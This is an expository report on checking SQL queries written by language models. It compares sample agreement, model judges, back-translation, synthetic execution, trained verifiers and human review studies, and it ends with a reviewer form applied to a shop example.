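When GPT-3.5 wrote a query, the fact that it ran was useful evidence that it was correct. DeepEye-SQL writes 12 queries, repairs those that fail and then chooses among the results, so almost every query it presents will run. Once a system has used execution errors to improve its queries, running without an error is only weak evidence that the final query is correct.

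In other tests, most wrong queries also ran without an error. In the test by Liang and colleagues, nearly all of GPT Sol's wrong queries ran. In *ESQ-Bench* (2026), 94 of GPT-4o's 95 queries ran on an Oracle database, but only 75 matched the reference result.

An empty result is still worth a warning, but how strongly it suggests an error depends on the data. Venkat and Anjali found that when GPT-5.1's final result was empty, its answer was right only 6.5% and 3.2% of the time in two runs on BIRD. On Spider, answers with empty results were right 73.0% of the time, compared with 92.6% for all answers. An empty list may well be the correct answer to a question such as "Which orders are overdue?"

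## Using language models to check queries that have no trusted answer

A query that runs without an error may still answer the wrong question, so a useful check must compare what the query computes with what the user asked. Language models can attempt this without a reference query. Developers mainly do this by sampling several queries and checking whether they agree, asking a model to critique the query, having a model translate the SQL back into a question, or running the SQL on a small invented database for which a model has predicted the answer.

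Each method makes two kinds of mistake. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong queries it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct queries it rejects.

### Agreement among repeated samples

In a method called self-consistency, the system gives a model the schema and asks it the same question several times. The answers need to vary, so the system usually uses a higher temperature, a setting that makes the model pick less likely words more often. The system then groups the queries that agree and uses each group's share of the samples as a confidence score. If six of eight samples agree, their query scores 0.75.

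*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) compared three ways of grouping sampled SQL queries. The first runs the queries and groups those that return the same rows. The other two group queries without running them, one by similar text and the other by the tables, columns and values they use. With GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, grouping by result had an AUROC of 0.76, and the other two methods had 0.74.

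Richardson used the same model and benchmark, but agreement did worse, scoring 0.675 for identical text, 0.619 for the same structure and 0.613 for the same result. One likely reason is that Richardson scored only the most common query for each question, while Entezari Maleki and colleagues appear to have scored every sample. Their set would then include queries that match no other sample, which are probably wrong and easy to rank low. A company that shows users only the most common query should expect figures closer to Richardson's.

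Agreement between samples measures how stable an answer is, and a stable answer can still be wrong. If a model joins orders to shipments in all eight samples, all eight return the same wrong answer of 250 for the shop, and the agreement score is 1.0. Richardson found agreement less informative on simple queries (0.638) than on those with complex logic (0.690), because the model often made the same mistake in every sample. Agreement was most informative on queries that contained another query (0.804), where the samples differed visibly when the model had trouble.

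A single query can also be scored, because a model assigns a probability to each word fragment it writes. The average probability had an AUROC of 0.669 in Richardson's test. Entezari Maleki and colleagues got from 0.75 to 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini on BIRD by ignoring fragments that do not affect the result, such as spacing, and by combining the probabilities of equivalent spellings. Some suppliers, including Anthropic, do not give customers these probabilities.

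Asking a model how confident it is works badly. On BIRD, the confidence stated by four older models had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.63. When Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review and revise its own queries, the model gave 99% of them a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 46.8% were correct.

### Three ways to examine a single query

In a direct critique, a model gets the question, the schema and the SQL and decides whether the query is correct. Richardson prompts the model to review the query strictly and answer only YES or NO, then uses the probability it assigns to YES as the score. Alrashed and colleagues ran the critique in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the query, so that the model's earlier reasoning could not influence its verdict.

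Back-translation takes the same three inputs but uses them separately:

1. A model gets the SQL and the schema, but not the user's question, and writes the question that the SQL would answer.
2. A second call compares this question with the user's and scores the match from 1 to 5.
3. The verifier accepts the query if the score is 4 or 5.

The first call must not include the user's question, because the model might repeat it instead of describing the SQL. For the faulty shop query, a careful description would be "What do the order amounts add up to, counting each order once per shipment?" The second call could then detect that this differs from the manager's question. A looser description, such as "What is the total value of shipped orders?", would match the manager's question, and the incorrect total of 250 would go undetected.

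Synthetic execution also starts from the question, the schema and the SQL. A model either invents a few rows and works out the answer from them, or invents a plausible answer and builds rows that make it true. Database software then runs the SQL on those rows, and the verifier accepts the query only if the result equals the model's answer. If the rows contain only three orders and four shipments, for example, a model can find the right total by simple arithmetic, without having to write a correct join.

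In the shop example, this method exposes the double count only if the invented rows include a split shipment. The method does not read the real tables, which helps when a company cannot share them. However, the schema Alrashed and colleagues supplied included sample values and statistics about the data. A company with strict privacy rules might have to remove these and accept weaker checks.

### How many wrong queries get through

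Alrashed and colleagues tested all three methods on questions from BIRD, Spider and KaggleDBQA, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model. The wrong queries were real mistakes by a strong text-to-SQL system, so most were close to correct. A query counted as correct if its result matched the reference query's result.

| Checks that must accept the query | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Model calls | Average time |
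|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% | 1 | 8 seconds |
| Back-translation | 65.8% | 15.8% | 2 | 41 seconds |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% | 2 | 51 seconds |
| Back-translation and synthetic execution | 40.2% | 30.5% | 4 | Over 90 seconds |
| All three | 36.4% | 32.6% | 5 | About 101 seconds |

The last time is the sum of the times for the three checks. Running them in parallel would take about 51 seconds, the time of the slowest check.

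Direct critique is the most common method in existing systems, but it accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong queries. Requiring all three checks to accept a query cut that share to about a third, but also rejected about a third of the correct queries. Adding worked examples to the back-translation prompt made that check more lenient: it accepted 71.5% of the wrong queries and rejected 12.7% of the correct ones.

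The combinations also show which checks make the same mistakes. If two checks erred independently, the share of wrong queries that both accept would be the product of their false acceptance rates. For back-translation and synthetic execution, this is

$$0.658 \times 0.595 \approx 0.39,$$

close to the measured 0.402. For critique and synthetic execution, the product is 0.46 and the measured rate 0.463. But for critique and back-translation, the product is 0.51 and the measured rate 0.603, so these two tend to miss the same errors. This is probably because both depend on a model reading the SQL, while synthetic execution runs it. A company that can afford only two checks would do better to combine one that reads the query with one that runs it.

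The audit found many of the reference queries faulty, so some of the apparent mistakes were correct decisions. Alrashed and colleagues used that audit to re-estimate the rates for synthetic execution alone. Its false rejection rate fell from 16.9% to about 4.2% (99% interval 1.8% to 8.6%), and its false acceptance rate fell from 59.5% to about 41.2% (99% interval 32.5% to 49.8%). A rejection is therefore a strong warning, but an acceptance is only moderately reassuring. If one in five of a system's queries were wrong, about one in ten of the accepted queries would still be wrong at these rates.

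The researchers also examined 40 decisions by back-translation and synthetic execution together. The wrong queries that passed often left out a requested column or loosened a filter, for example by replacing `AND` with `OR`. The correct queries that failed often computed the answer in an unusual way or added a clean-up step that the question didn't ask for. Sometimes the error came from the invented test. For a question about the average height of neutral superheroes, the invented data recorded missing heights as −1, which distorted the average.

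The rates also depend on the questions. Synthetic execution accepted 34.5% of the wrong queries for BIRD's most difficult questions, but 74.3% for Spider's most difficult questions. A company therefore cannot assume that any of these figures will hold for its own database.

### Using invented data to choose between two queries

A single set of invented rows may miss the one case that matters. Li, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *DPC*, describe a system that builds its test data around a specific disagreement:

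1. The system samples several queries and groups them by their results on the real database.
2. It takes one query from each of the two largest groups.
3. A model invents rows, and tries again if the two queries return the same result on them.
4. The model writes a Python program that answers the user's question on those rows.
5. The system picks the query whose result is closer to the program's.

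If one shop query returned 250 and the other 150, the invented rows would have to make the two queries return different results, most likely by including a split shipment. But before the shop's first split shipment, the system would put both queries in the same group and never compare them.

Li and colleagues tested DPC on 500 BIRD questions with five candidate queries each. With the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DPC was 47.6% accurate, compared with 46.4% for choosing from the largest group. When the largest group was wrong, DPC found the right query 21.4% of the time. That rate seems to cover only the 56 or so questions for which another candidate was right, so it amounts to about 12 questions. When the largest group was right, DPC chose a wrong query 3.0% of the time.

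With GPT-5, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.2%, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 51.2% to 53.4%. These gains are modest, perhaps partly because the same model writes both the SQL and the Python. If it misreads "shipped late in 2023" as referring to orders placed in 2023, it can make that mistake in both languages.

### Which signals predict a correct answer

Richardson measured many of these signals on the same set of GPT-4o-mini's queries, so they are easier to compare than results from separate studies. The judges were models that gave a direct critique based on the schema, the question, BIRD's background notes and the SQL, without seeing the query's result.

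| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Tables and columns seem relevant to the question | 0.553 |
| Samples return the same result | 0.613 |
| Average probability of the query's word fragments | 0.669 |
| Samples have identical text | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together | 0.822 |

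All three judges beat sample agreement by more than chance would explain. GPT-4o did especially well on questions that need a ratio or percentage, scoring 0.813 against 0.716 for agreement. Agreement scored slightly higher on queries that group rows, but there were only 69 of those. Even the best single judge would rank a wrong query above a correct one in more than a fifth of pairs.

A second judge helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose that each judge's score is the right score plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

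$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

Averaging two judges' scores halves the variance if their errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), but doesn't help if they always make the same errors ($\rho = 1$). The scores of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.43. Part of this comes from both models giving correct queries higher scores, so their errors are probably less correlated than their scores.

Models from different suppliers are trained differently, so they are less likely to share a misunderstanding. But Richardson reports no pair of judges from the same supplier, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from using a different supplier and how much from having a second judge.

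Richardson also fitted the combined score to questions with known answers and tested it on others. The resulting probabilities were off by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 32 for GPT-4o's raw scores and 21 for Claude's. A company would need a reference set from its own databases to do the same.

Sample agreement may add little when a strong judge is available. Combining agreement with GPT-4o's verdict scored 0.754, slightly below GPT-4o alone. Venkat and Anjali, however, found that averaging agreement with a judge's score ranked answers better than agreement alone in every evaluation. But in their tests the same model wrote and judged the answers, and the gain was smaller when they counted an answer as correct only if its result matched the reference.

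A judge also helps less when it is weaker than the model that wrote the query. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.724 when judging its own queries but 0.677 when judging those of the stronger GPT-4.1-mini. Sample agreement scored 0.641 on the GPT-4.1-mini queries. To detect a mistake, a judge often has to work out the right approach, and a stronger model's remaining mistakes tend to be on questions that are also hard for the weaker model. A company that uses one of the best models to write SQL therefore needs a judge of similar strength, preferably from another supplier.

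### Training a verifier

Instead of calling a large general model for every query, a company can train a smaller one to recognise wrong SQL. Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models*, describe a method called GradeSQL:

1. A model writes 32 queries for each training question.
2. The database runs them. Queries that match the reference result get the label "Yes", the others get "No", and those that fail to run are dropped.
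3. A second model trains on the question, schema and SQL to predict the label.
4. For a new query, the probability of "Yes" is the score.

This needs no manual labelling beyond the reference queries, but it has the same weaknesses as execution accuracy. If the shop's training data contained no split shipments, the double-counting query would get the label "Yes", and the verifier would learn to approve it.

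Tritto and colleagues used the scores to choose among 32 queries per question on BIRD, all written by the specialised model OmniSQL-7B. A single query was right 63.9% of the time. Choosing the most common result raised this to 67.0%, and choosing the query with the highest GradeSQL score raised it to 68.9%. At least one of the 32 queries was right for 80.6% of the questions, so the verifier achieved only about 30% of the possible gain over a single query. A verifier more than four times as large did slightly worse, at 68.2%.

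Deciding whether to trust a single query is harder than choosing among several for the same question, which requires only a relative ranking. It is especially hard on an unfamiliar database. Richardson trained four verifiers on 6,400 labelled queries. Their AUROCs were between 0.766 and 0.798 on new questions about databases in the training data, but fell to about 0.66 or 0.67 on databases outside it. GPT-4o without special training scored 0.710 when Richardson averaged its results over the databases in the same way.

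Adding 20 more databases to the training data raised one verifier's score on unseen databases only from 0.659 to 0.682. The verifiers had probably learned which columns and forms of query tend to go wrong in particular databases. That can help a company whose databases rarely change, as long as it has enough labelled queries and retrains the verifier when it adds a database.

Scores from GradeSQL also do not explain what is wrong with a query. Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSQL*, a study from Oracle, built a verifier whose decisions developers can trace to specific findings. It turns each query into 67 features in five groups:

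| Group | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 10 | Is the time period in the question clear? |
| Question planning | 5 | Does the SQL return the kind of output requested? |
| Match with the schema | 32 | Does the schema support this join? |
| SQL structure | 10 | Does the query use `DISTINCT` or `LIMIT`? |
| Match with the request | 10 | Does the grouping fit the question? |

A parser extracts the features about SQL structure, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 supply the evidence for the other features. A classifier of seven decision trees then uses the features to estimate the probability that the query is correct, and TraceSQL accepts the query if that probability is at least 0.5. The researchers trained the classifier on 2,000 queries from GradeSQL's data, half of them correct.

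On 1,521 generated queries from 11 unseen BIRD databases, TraceSQL had an AUROC of 0.645, and GradeSQL's 7-billion-parameter model had 0.583. TraceSQL accepted only 60.2% of BIRD's reference queries and GradeSQL accepted only 62.8%, though faulty references probably account for some of the rejections.

TraceSQL's most important features included whether the query used `DISTINCT`, `LIMIT` or a calculation such as a sum. These features give little information about what the user meant, and may predict errors less well on a company's own questions. TraceSQL's explanations could help a developer investigate a query, but its verdicts are too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether to show a user an answer.

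### Testing a judge on a company's own queries

Published error rates can be a poor guide to how well a judge performs in a particular company. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) audits a judge, GPT-4o-mini, in a system that creates and checks test questions about a table of telecom customers. Analysts had complained that it rejected sensible queries. Two of the researchers labelled 200 random queries and 234 that came mainly from those the judge had rejected. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

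| Judge | Random queries | Mostly disputed queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

About two-thirds of the original judge's false rejections came from misreading one column, which held income grades from A to E, plus "z" for customers who had not provided one. The judge received the first ten rows of each result. When these included "E", "z" or a missing value, it treated that value as invalid and rejected the query, although the question had not asked to exclude anything.

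Removing the rows from the prompt raised kappa on the disputed queries from 0.04 to 0.37, but it also raised the share of wrong queries that the judge accepted from 14% to 60%. Replacing the model worked better than any of the four prompt changes that Liu, Wu and Fang tried. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that a company can run on its own computers, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7.

The results for strong judges are encouraging, but the task was easier than most warehouse work. All the questions concerned one table, so no query had to join different tables. Before a query reached the judge, at least two of three models had also agreed on its result, and roughly nine in ten queries were right.

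Adding a weak judge to a stronger one made the verdicts worse. GPT-5.4-mini disagreed with the weaker GPT-4o-mini on 154 of the disputed queries and was right on 142 of them. GPT-5.4-mini alone had a kappa of 0.63. Rejecting a query when either judge objected lowered kappa to 0.07, and rejecting it only when both objected lowered it to 0.57.

By contrast, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen and Claude worked well together. They gave the same verdict on 89.7% of the disputed queries (kappa 0.79), and the system sends the rest to people. Before adding a judge, a company can examine where the models disagree. If one model is nearly always right when two disagree, the other adds mostly noise.

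Judges can also become less reliable on a new database. On the financial database in BIRD, where column names such as `A3` don't describe the data, GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 17.0% of the queries, up from 4.7% on the telecom data. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 1.6% to 7.5%. Liu, Wu and Fang repeat their audit whenever the schema or a judge's model version changes.

A judge should also be tested on the decision it will make, which is whether a query is correct. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that model judges at Amazon agreed with experts in 83% of the cases where the experts had a clear preference. But these judges compared the SQL of competing systems, and one query can be better than another while both are wrong. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) provides a more direct test because it includes 999 wrong queries, covering nine categories of error. A company could use it to eliminate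 weak judges, but the errors come from older models on public databases, so the company would still need to test the remaining judges on its own queries.

### Rules that the judge never received

No judge can reliably apply a business rule that is missing from its inputs. For example, two companies might have the same schema but define revenue differently. If someone asks for last month's revenue and the system writes a query that adds up all sales, the query is right at the company that reports revenue before refunds but wrong at the one that subtracts them.

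A judge that sees only the question, query and schema gets identical inputs from both companies. If it accepts the query with probability $a$, then its false acceptance rate at the first company is $a$ and its false rejection rate at the second is $1-a$. The two always add up to

$$a + (1-a) = 1,$$

just as they would if the judge tossed a coin. A stronger model may know which rule is more common and so be right at more companies. But it cannot tell that a particular company uses the other rule. Adding a judge from another supplier does not help either, because it has the same information.

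Repeated samples have this problem too. Venkat and Anjali point out that samples can agree because a model reads the question the same way each time, even if that reading doesn't fit a definition the model has never seen. In the health insurance case, "MA members" meant people in Medicare Advantage, but several models could all have chosen the broader Medicare filter.

Written rules can help a model check queries. When GPT-4o-mini judged queries in Richardson's test, its AUROC was 0.692 with only the question and the SQL, and 0.688 when it also had the schema. Adding BIRD's background notes, which explain terms and formulas, raised it to 0.724. It is unclear whether a company gains more by giving these notes to the model that writes the query or to the one that checks it. Venkat and Anjali plan to test each separately and both together.

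If the rule itself is wrong, giving it to both models can hide the error. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a system with separate checks before and after a query runs. Both sets of checks rely on the same semantic layer, a store of approved metric definitions that software compiles into SQL, so both can miss a mistake in a definition. The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed in one test were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed in another.

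A verifier that has the definition should also make clear how much it tested. Zhu and colleagues built one that reports one of three main outcomes. "Nonconforming" comes with example data on which the query breaks the definition, so a person can confirm the error. "Not Refuted" means the verifier found no such example within stated limits. "Inconclusive" comes with a reason, such as a query that timed out.

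## What human reviewers catch and miss

A human reviewer may know facts that no model judge has been given, such as which refunds the company subtracts from revenue. But reviewers also approve wrong queries, even when they read SQL well and expect mistakes.

### What a careful review involves

Before reading any SQL, a careful reviewer restates the question in full. For the shop, this might be "Add up the amounts of all orders with at least one shipment, counting each order once." The person who asked can confirm this without knowing SQL. The reviewer then finds out how the company defines the metric, for example whether a partly shipped order counts as shipped. The metric's owner has to decide that.

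Checking the tables and filters takes knowledge of both SQL and the business. Someone who reads SQL can list the filters and look up the stored values, but someone who knows the business has to confirm that the list fits the question. In the health insurance case, a clinical reviewer noticed that the query had merged two groups of patients. Testing the joins requires knowing SQL and the tables' keys, but little about the business. The last step, comparing the result with a trusted figure, requires someone who knows what that figure covers.

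Restating the question can reveal that it has more than one meaning. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) describes a tool that groups a model's candidate queries by their results and helps the user choose between them. Four of the 12 computer science students and professionals who tried it said they had not noticed a question was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One had never considered whether films "lasting 2 hours" meant exactly two hours or longer. Five found a version they considered more useful than the one they first had in mind.

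### Checking a model's SQL or writing it by hand

Checking a model's SQL seems faster than writing a query from scratch, but it may not be more accurate. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, recruited 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL and randomly split them into two groups of ten. One group used a commercial text-to-SQL tool running on GPT-4o, now an old model, and could read and edit its SQL before running it. The other group wrote SQL by hand in Snowflake's editor. Everyone answered the same 12 BIRD questions, with hints that named the columns to use.

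| | AI tool | SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 7.0 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers that ran and looked plausible | 34 of 65 | 26 of 43 |

After adjusting for question difficulty and differences between people, the researchers estimate that the tool cut the time per question by 31%. Most wrong answers in both groups were silent errors. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the AI tool submitted a filter that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors with the surname Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

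The 18-point gap in accuracy is inconclusive. Its p-value is 0.08, which means that if the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 39 points worse with the tool to 2 points better. Each person's 12 answers are not independent, because some people are better at such tasks than others, so the sample is effectively 20 people rather than 240 answers. Treating all 240 answers as independent would wrongly lower the p-value to about 0.004. One person also lost 11 answers because the tool timed out. Without that session, the gap shrinks to 14 points and the p-value rises to 0.14.

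The hints and the payment could also have affected the gap. The hints may have helped one group more than the other. Everyone received a flat $100, so participants earned nothing extra for checking carefully, and it is easier to accept a finished query than to submit a half-written one. Readers may still come across the first version of the paper, which reported opposite accuracy results. Ipeirotis and Zheng dropped those figures because they could not trace them to the raw data, then regraded every submitted query.

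The study also doesn't show how many wrong queries people catch, because the tool did not record the model's first query before people edited it. Suppose that the first query is right with probability $a$, that people repair a wrong query with probability $r$, and that they spoil a right one with probability $b$. The final accuracy is then

$$a(1-b) + (1-a)r.$$

A result of 46% could come from a model that is right 40% of the time, with users who fix 10% of its wrong queries and break none of its right ones. It could equally come from a model that is right 60% of the time, with users who fix 10% of its wrong queries but break 30% of its right ones. To measure a catch rate, researchers would have to plant known errors and record which ones people notice, as Ipeirotis and Zheng recommend for future research.

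### Do explanations and diagrams help?

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, studied repair directly. They gave 26 people, from SQL novices to experienced users, wrong queries that older models had written for Spider questions. Each person had 45 minutes to fix as many as possible. For each query, people had either a plain editor or one of three aids:

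- DIY splits the query into steps, explains each step in English and shows its result. Users can swap a wrong table or column by choosing another from a menu.
- SQLVis draws the query's tables and the links between them as a diagram.
- MISP asks the user questions in a chat and rewrites the query.

| Way of working | Queries repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain editing | 55% | 110 seconds |
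| DIY | 56% | 111 seconds |
| SQLVis | 60% | 116 seconds |
| MISP | 53% | 129 seconds |

These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.82 for accuracy and 0.52 for time). On easy queries, however, plain editing was clearly the fastest, at 32 seconds compared with 56 to 96 for the aids. Half of the participants ranked DIY as the most useful option, although it repaired almost exactly the same share of queries as plain editing.

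The type of error mattered more than the aid. People repaired 73% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones. They fixed 61% of queries with a wrong value but 48% of those with a faulty join, which also took the longest. In a second breakdown in the same paper, grouping errors were harder than join errors, so the exact order is uncertain. Grouping and join errors both involve several parts of a query, while a wrong value can often be fixed in one place.

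Participants spent about two minutes on each query, but they worked with small public databases and written questions, so that figure is a poor basis for planning a company's staffing. Because the study used only wrong queries, it measured how well people repair errors, not how often they would notice one among mostly correct queries.

A related tool, SQLucid, produced a much better result. Like DIY, it explains a query in English steps, but users can also edit the steps. If a question is about the first quarter and a step reads "Keep the records where month is January", the user can change this to "between January and March", and the system rewrites that part of the SQL. In *SQLucid*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the tool with 30 university students, half of whom had never used SQL. Each student had ten minutes per tool to answer eight Spider questions.

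| Tool | Tasks finished, out of 8 | Finished tasks that were correct | Confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 6.4 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 5.3 |
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 3.8 |

The two studies are easier to reconcile than these scores suggest. SQLucid's first query was already right in 48% of tasks, while every query in the repair study was wrong. If people started with 48% right, left those alone and repaired 55% of the rest, as plain editing did in the repair study, they would reach

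$$0.48 + 0.52 \times 0.55 \approx 77\%.$$

That is only eight points below SQLucid's score. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed, and SQLucid's accuracy excludes tasks that people skipped or did not reach.

SQLucid beat two other aids, but its test also had no plain-editing group, so the result doesn't show whether SQLucid beats reading and editing the SQL. The 15 people who had never used SQL could hardly have edited it directly. Some of the gain probably also comes from SQLucid's editable explanations, which let users add and delete steps. In the repair study, most participants found DIY useful for locating errors, but half did not find it useful for repairing them, because its menus could replace a name but not add a missing clause.

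SQLucid builds on an earlier tool called STEPS. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) reports that STEPS reached 97.9% accuracy in one test, at least 31 points ahead of three other interactive methods. But the model in that test did not fill in filter values, so the score does not cover wrong filter values, one of the most common silent errors in company queries. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite a 2020 study in which people interpreted queries about 20% faster with diagrams from a tool called QueryVis than from SQL text. The evidence that they also made fewer mistakes was weaker, so diagrams may save reviewers time but have not clearly made reviews more accurate.

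### Newer models and planted errors

Reviewers can now get help from much stronger models. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, gave 16 people four complex queries with planted errors. Half the participants had less than a year of SQL experience, and four had more than six years. Everyone had 20 minutes per query and could use ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for three of the queries, but only a search engine for the fourth.

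| | With ChatGPT | With search only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 43 | 16 |
| Finished | 32 | 5 |
| Finished and correct | 23 | 1 |

The difference between the search-only and ChatGPT tasks is large, but there were too few search-only tasks to measure it precisely. People who had a very capable model still did worse than the model alone. Of the 32 repairs they finished with ChatGPT's help, 9 were wrong. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to debug the same queries directly, it was right 90% to 100% of the time, although results varied by task and model.

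One reason is probably that people gave the model too little information. Of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, 33 included neither the task's requirements nor the schema. Some people left these out deliberately because they wanted a hint rather than a solution. Others may not have known what the model needed.

They also spent little time checking. The median time per task was 5.5 minutes for understanding the question and the query, and 1.3 minutes for verifying a solution. Thirteen of the 16 traced a query clause by clause at some point, and 13 ran one and looked at the output, but only three checked individual rows against the requirements. Two said they would have built a small test database given more time. A company could prepare such test data in advance.

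These results suggest that reviewers should use a strong model to check the logic, with the full question and schema in its prompt, and spend their own time on information the model cannot get. The planted errors broke requirements that the task stated in writing, but in a company the relevant rule may not be written down. The experts in the test by Liao and colleagues did far worse without such rules, so human reviewers need to find them too.

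### Reviewers who cannot read SQL

With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL answered an average of 5.4 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 5.9 for the experts. The questions came with full descriptions and the databases were small, but the result suggests that putting a query into plain English makes many errors visible, such as a filter for January when the question is about the first quarter.

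Joins are harder to explain. SQLucid describes a join with a sentence such as "Merge data in table flight and table travel." For the shop's faulty query, the equivalent would be:

1. Merge data in table orders and table shipments.
2. Return the sum of the amounts.

Both steps describe the query accurately, but neither reveals the double count. The table that SQLucid shows for step 1 would list order 1 twice, so a careful user could notice the problem in a table of three rows but would probably miss it in a table of three million. DIY's version of this check is weaker because it runs each step on a small sample of the database, and if the sample contains no split shipment, every step looks right. Someone who cannot read SQL therefore needs an automatic join test, or help from a colleague who can run one.

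People who don't know SQL can still do useful checks on the data. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), 22 employees of a large software company reviewed analyses by an earlier version of ChatGPT, most of which contained real errors. The code was in Python, which many of them didn't know well. One person noticed that a list of top Bollywood films included *Jurassic World*. Another found that the analysis of Nivea products had left out those sold as "Nivea Men", and a third doubted that a city could have 2,800 incoming flights a day.

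The researchers studied how people check analyses, so their results are only a rough measure of how much reviewers catch. Of the 52 recorded reviews, 13 covered correct analyses. Participants noticed no problem in 18 reviews, so at least five of those 18 covered a wrong analysis. The participants had just practised on an analysis with a planted error, so they were probably more alert than someone who has approved 50 correct answers in a row.

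### Explanations, confidence and trust

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. One person in the Python study used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, then approved the answer because it matched that expectation, which contained the same mistake. Another was sceptical of a table at first but accepted it after comparing the explanation with the code and data. In 41 of the 52 reviews, people started with the AI's procedure, so this kind of influence could be common.

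How a tool produces its explanation also matters. SQLucid generates its steps from the SQL by fixed rules, so they describe what the query does. A language model that sees the user's question before writing the explanation may just repeat the question, as can happen in back-translation. A reviewer who read only that explanation would approve the shop's 250.

Better presentation can increase confidence more than accuracy. In a second study with eight people, Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with a version that showed only the English steps. Highlighting the relevant data and showing intermediate results raised accuracy from 81.6% to 84.3% and the number of tasks people finished from 4.9 to 6.4. People also felt significantly more confident in their answers. In the main study, people who used DIY rated their confidence at 5.3 out of 7, though a third of the answers they finished were wrong.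 In the debugging study, people who used ChatGPT rated their trust in its responses at a median of 6 out of 7.

Using 11 sessions with clear audio, Ipeirotis and Zheng examined whether people's remarks during a task were related to getting the answer right. With the AI tool, answers were right in 57% of tasks where the person made a positive remark, such as "looks good", and in 38% of tasks without one. For people writing SQL by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Confusion may be more informative. With the tool, answers were right in 31% of tasks where the person sounded confused at some point, and in 67% of tasks where they did not. By hand, the figures were 57% and 88%. A reviewer's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a query is right, but anything that confused them is worth recording.

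### When experts disagree

Qualified reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same work. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), people with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 data analyses by AI agents for major errors in method. Three people judged each analysis, without knowing that an AI had written it. At least two of the three passed 31 of the analyses (78%), and the average reviewer passed 69%. These figures imply that reviewers disagreed on at least 10 of the 40.

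The analyses were statistical and open-ended, so disagreement is probably more common there than over a simple SQL total. But expert audits of BIRD's reference queries have also produced very different error rates. A second look can settle disagreements that come from an oversight, but a majority vote is a poor way to settle those that come from different readings of the question. If two reviewers think "shipped late in 2023" refers to the shipping date and one thinks it refers to the order date, the person who asked the question should decide.

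For important figures, two people should each write down a verdict before discussing it. If the second reviewer has seen the first one's verdict, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the figure is correct.

### Measuring a team's catch rate

Because the published studies mostly measure repair, a company has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate. It can mix wrong queries with correct ones, hide which are which, and count how many of each the reviewers approve. This gives false acceptance and false rejection rates, the same measures used for an automatic verifier. The test needs correct queries because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. It also needs enough wrong queries to narrow the estimate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the 95% interval for their true catch rate is about 46% to 72%.

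The wrong queries should be mistakes the company's own system has made. Planted errors can be too easy to catch, as they were for the automatic checks that Venkat and Anjali tested. Even those that relied on a model judge withheld 70% to 90% of the planted errors. Human reviewers may also do better on planted errors than on real ones.

### A review form

The form below addresses the failures these studies found, but it still needs testing on a company's own errors. Reviewers fill in the first three entries before they see the query, its explanation or its result, so a convincing answer cannot shape what they expect. The join test has its own entry because a plain-English explanation can hide a double count. Reviewers record evidence instead of a confidence rating, because people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The right-hand column shows how the form would work for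 the shop's faulty query.

| Entry | Who fills it in | Shop example |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Question in full**, including dates and what to count once | Person who asked | Total amount of all orders with at least one shipment, each order counted once |
| **2. Metric definition** and who approved it | Owner of the metric | Use the full order amount, even if only part of the order has shipped; approved by the sales manager |
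| **3. Expected size or upper limit**, and its source | Someone who knows the business | At most 150, the ledger total for all orders |
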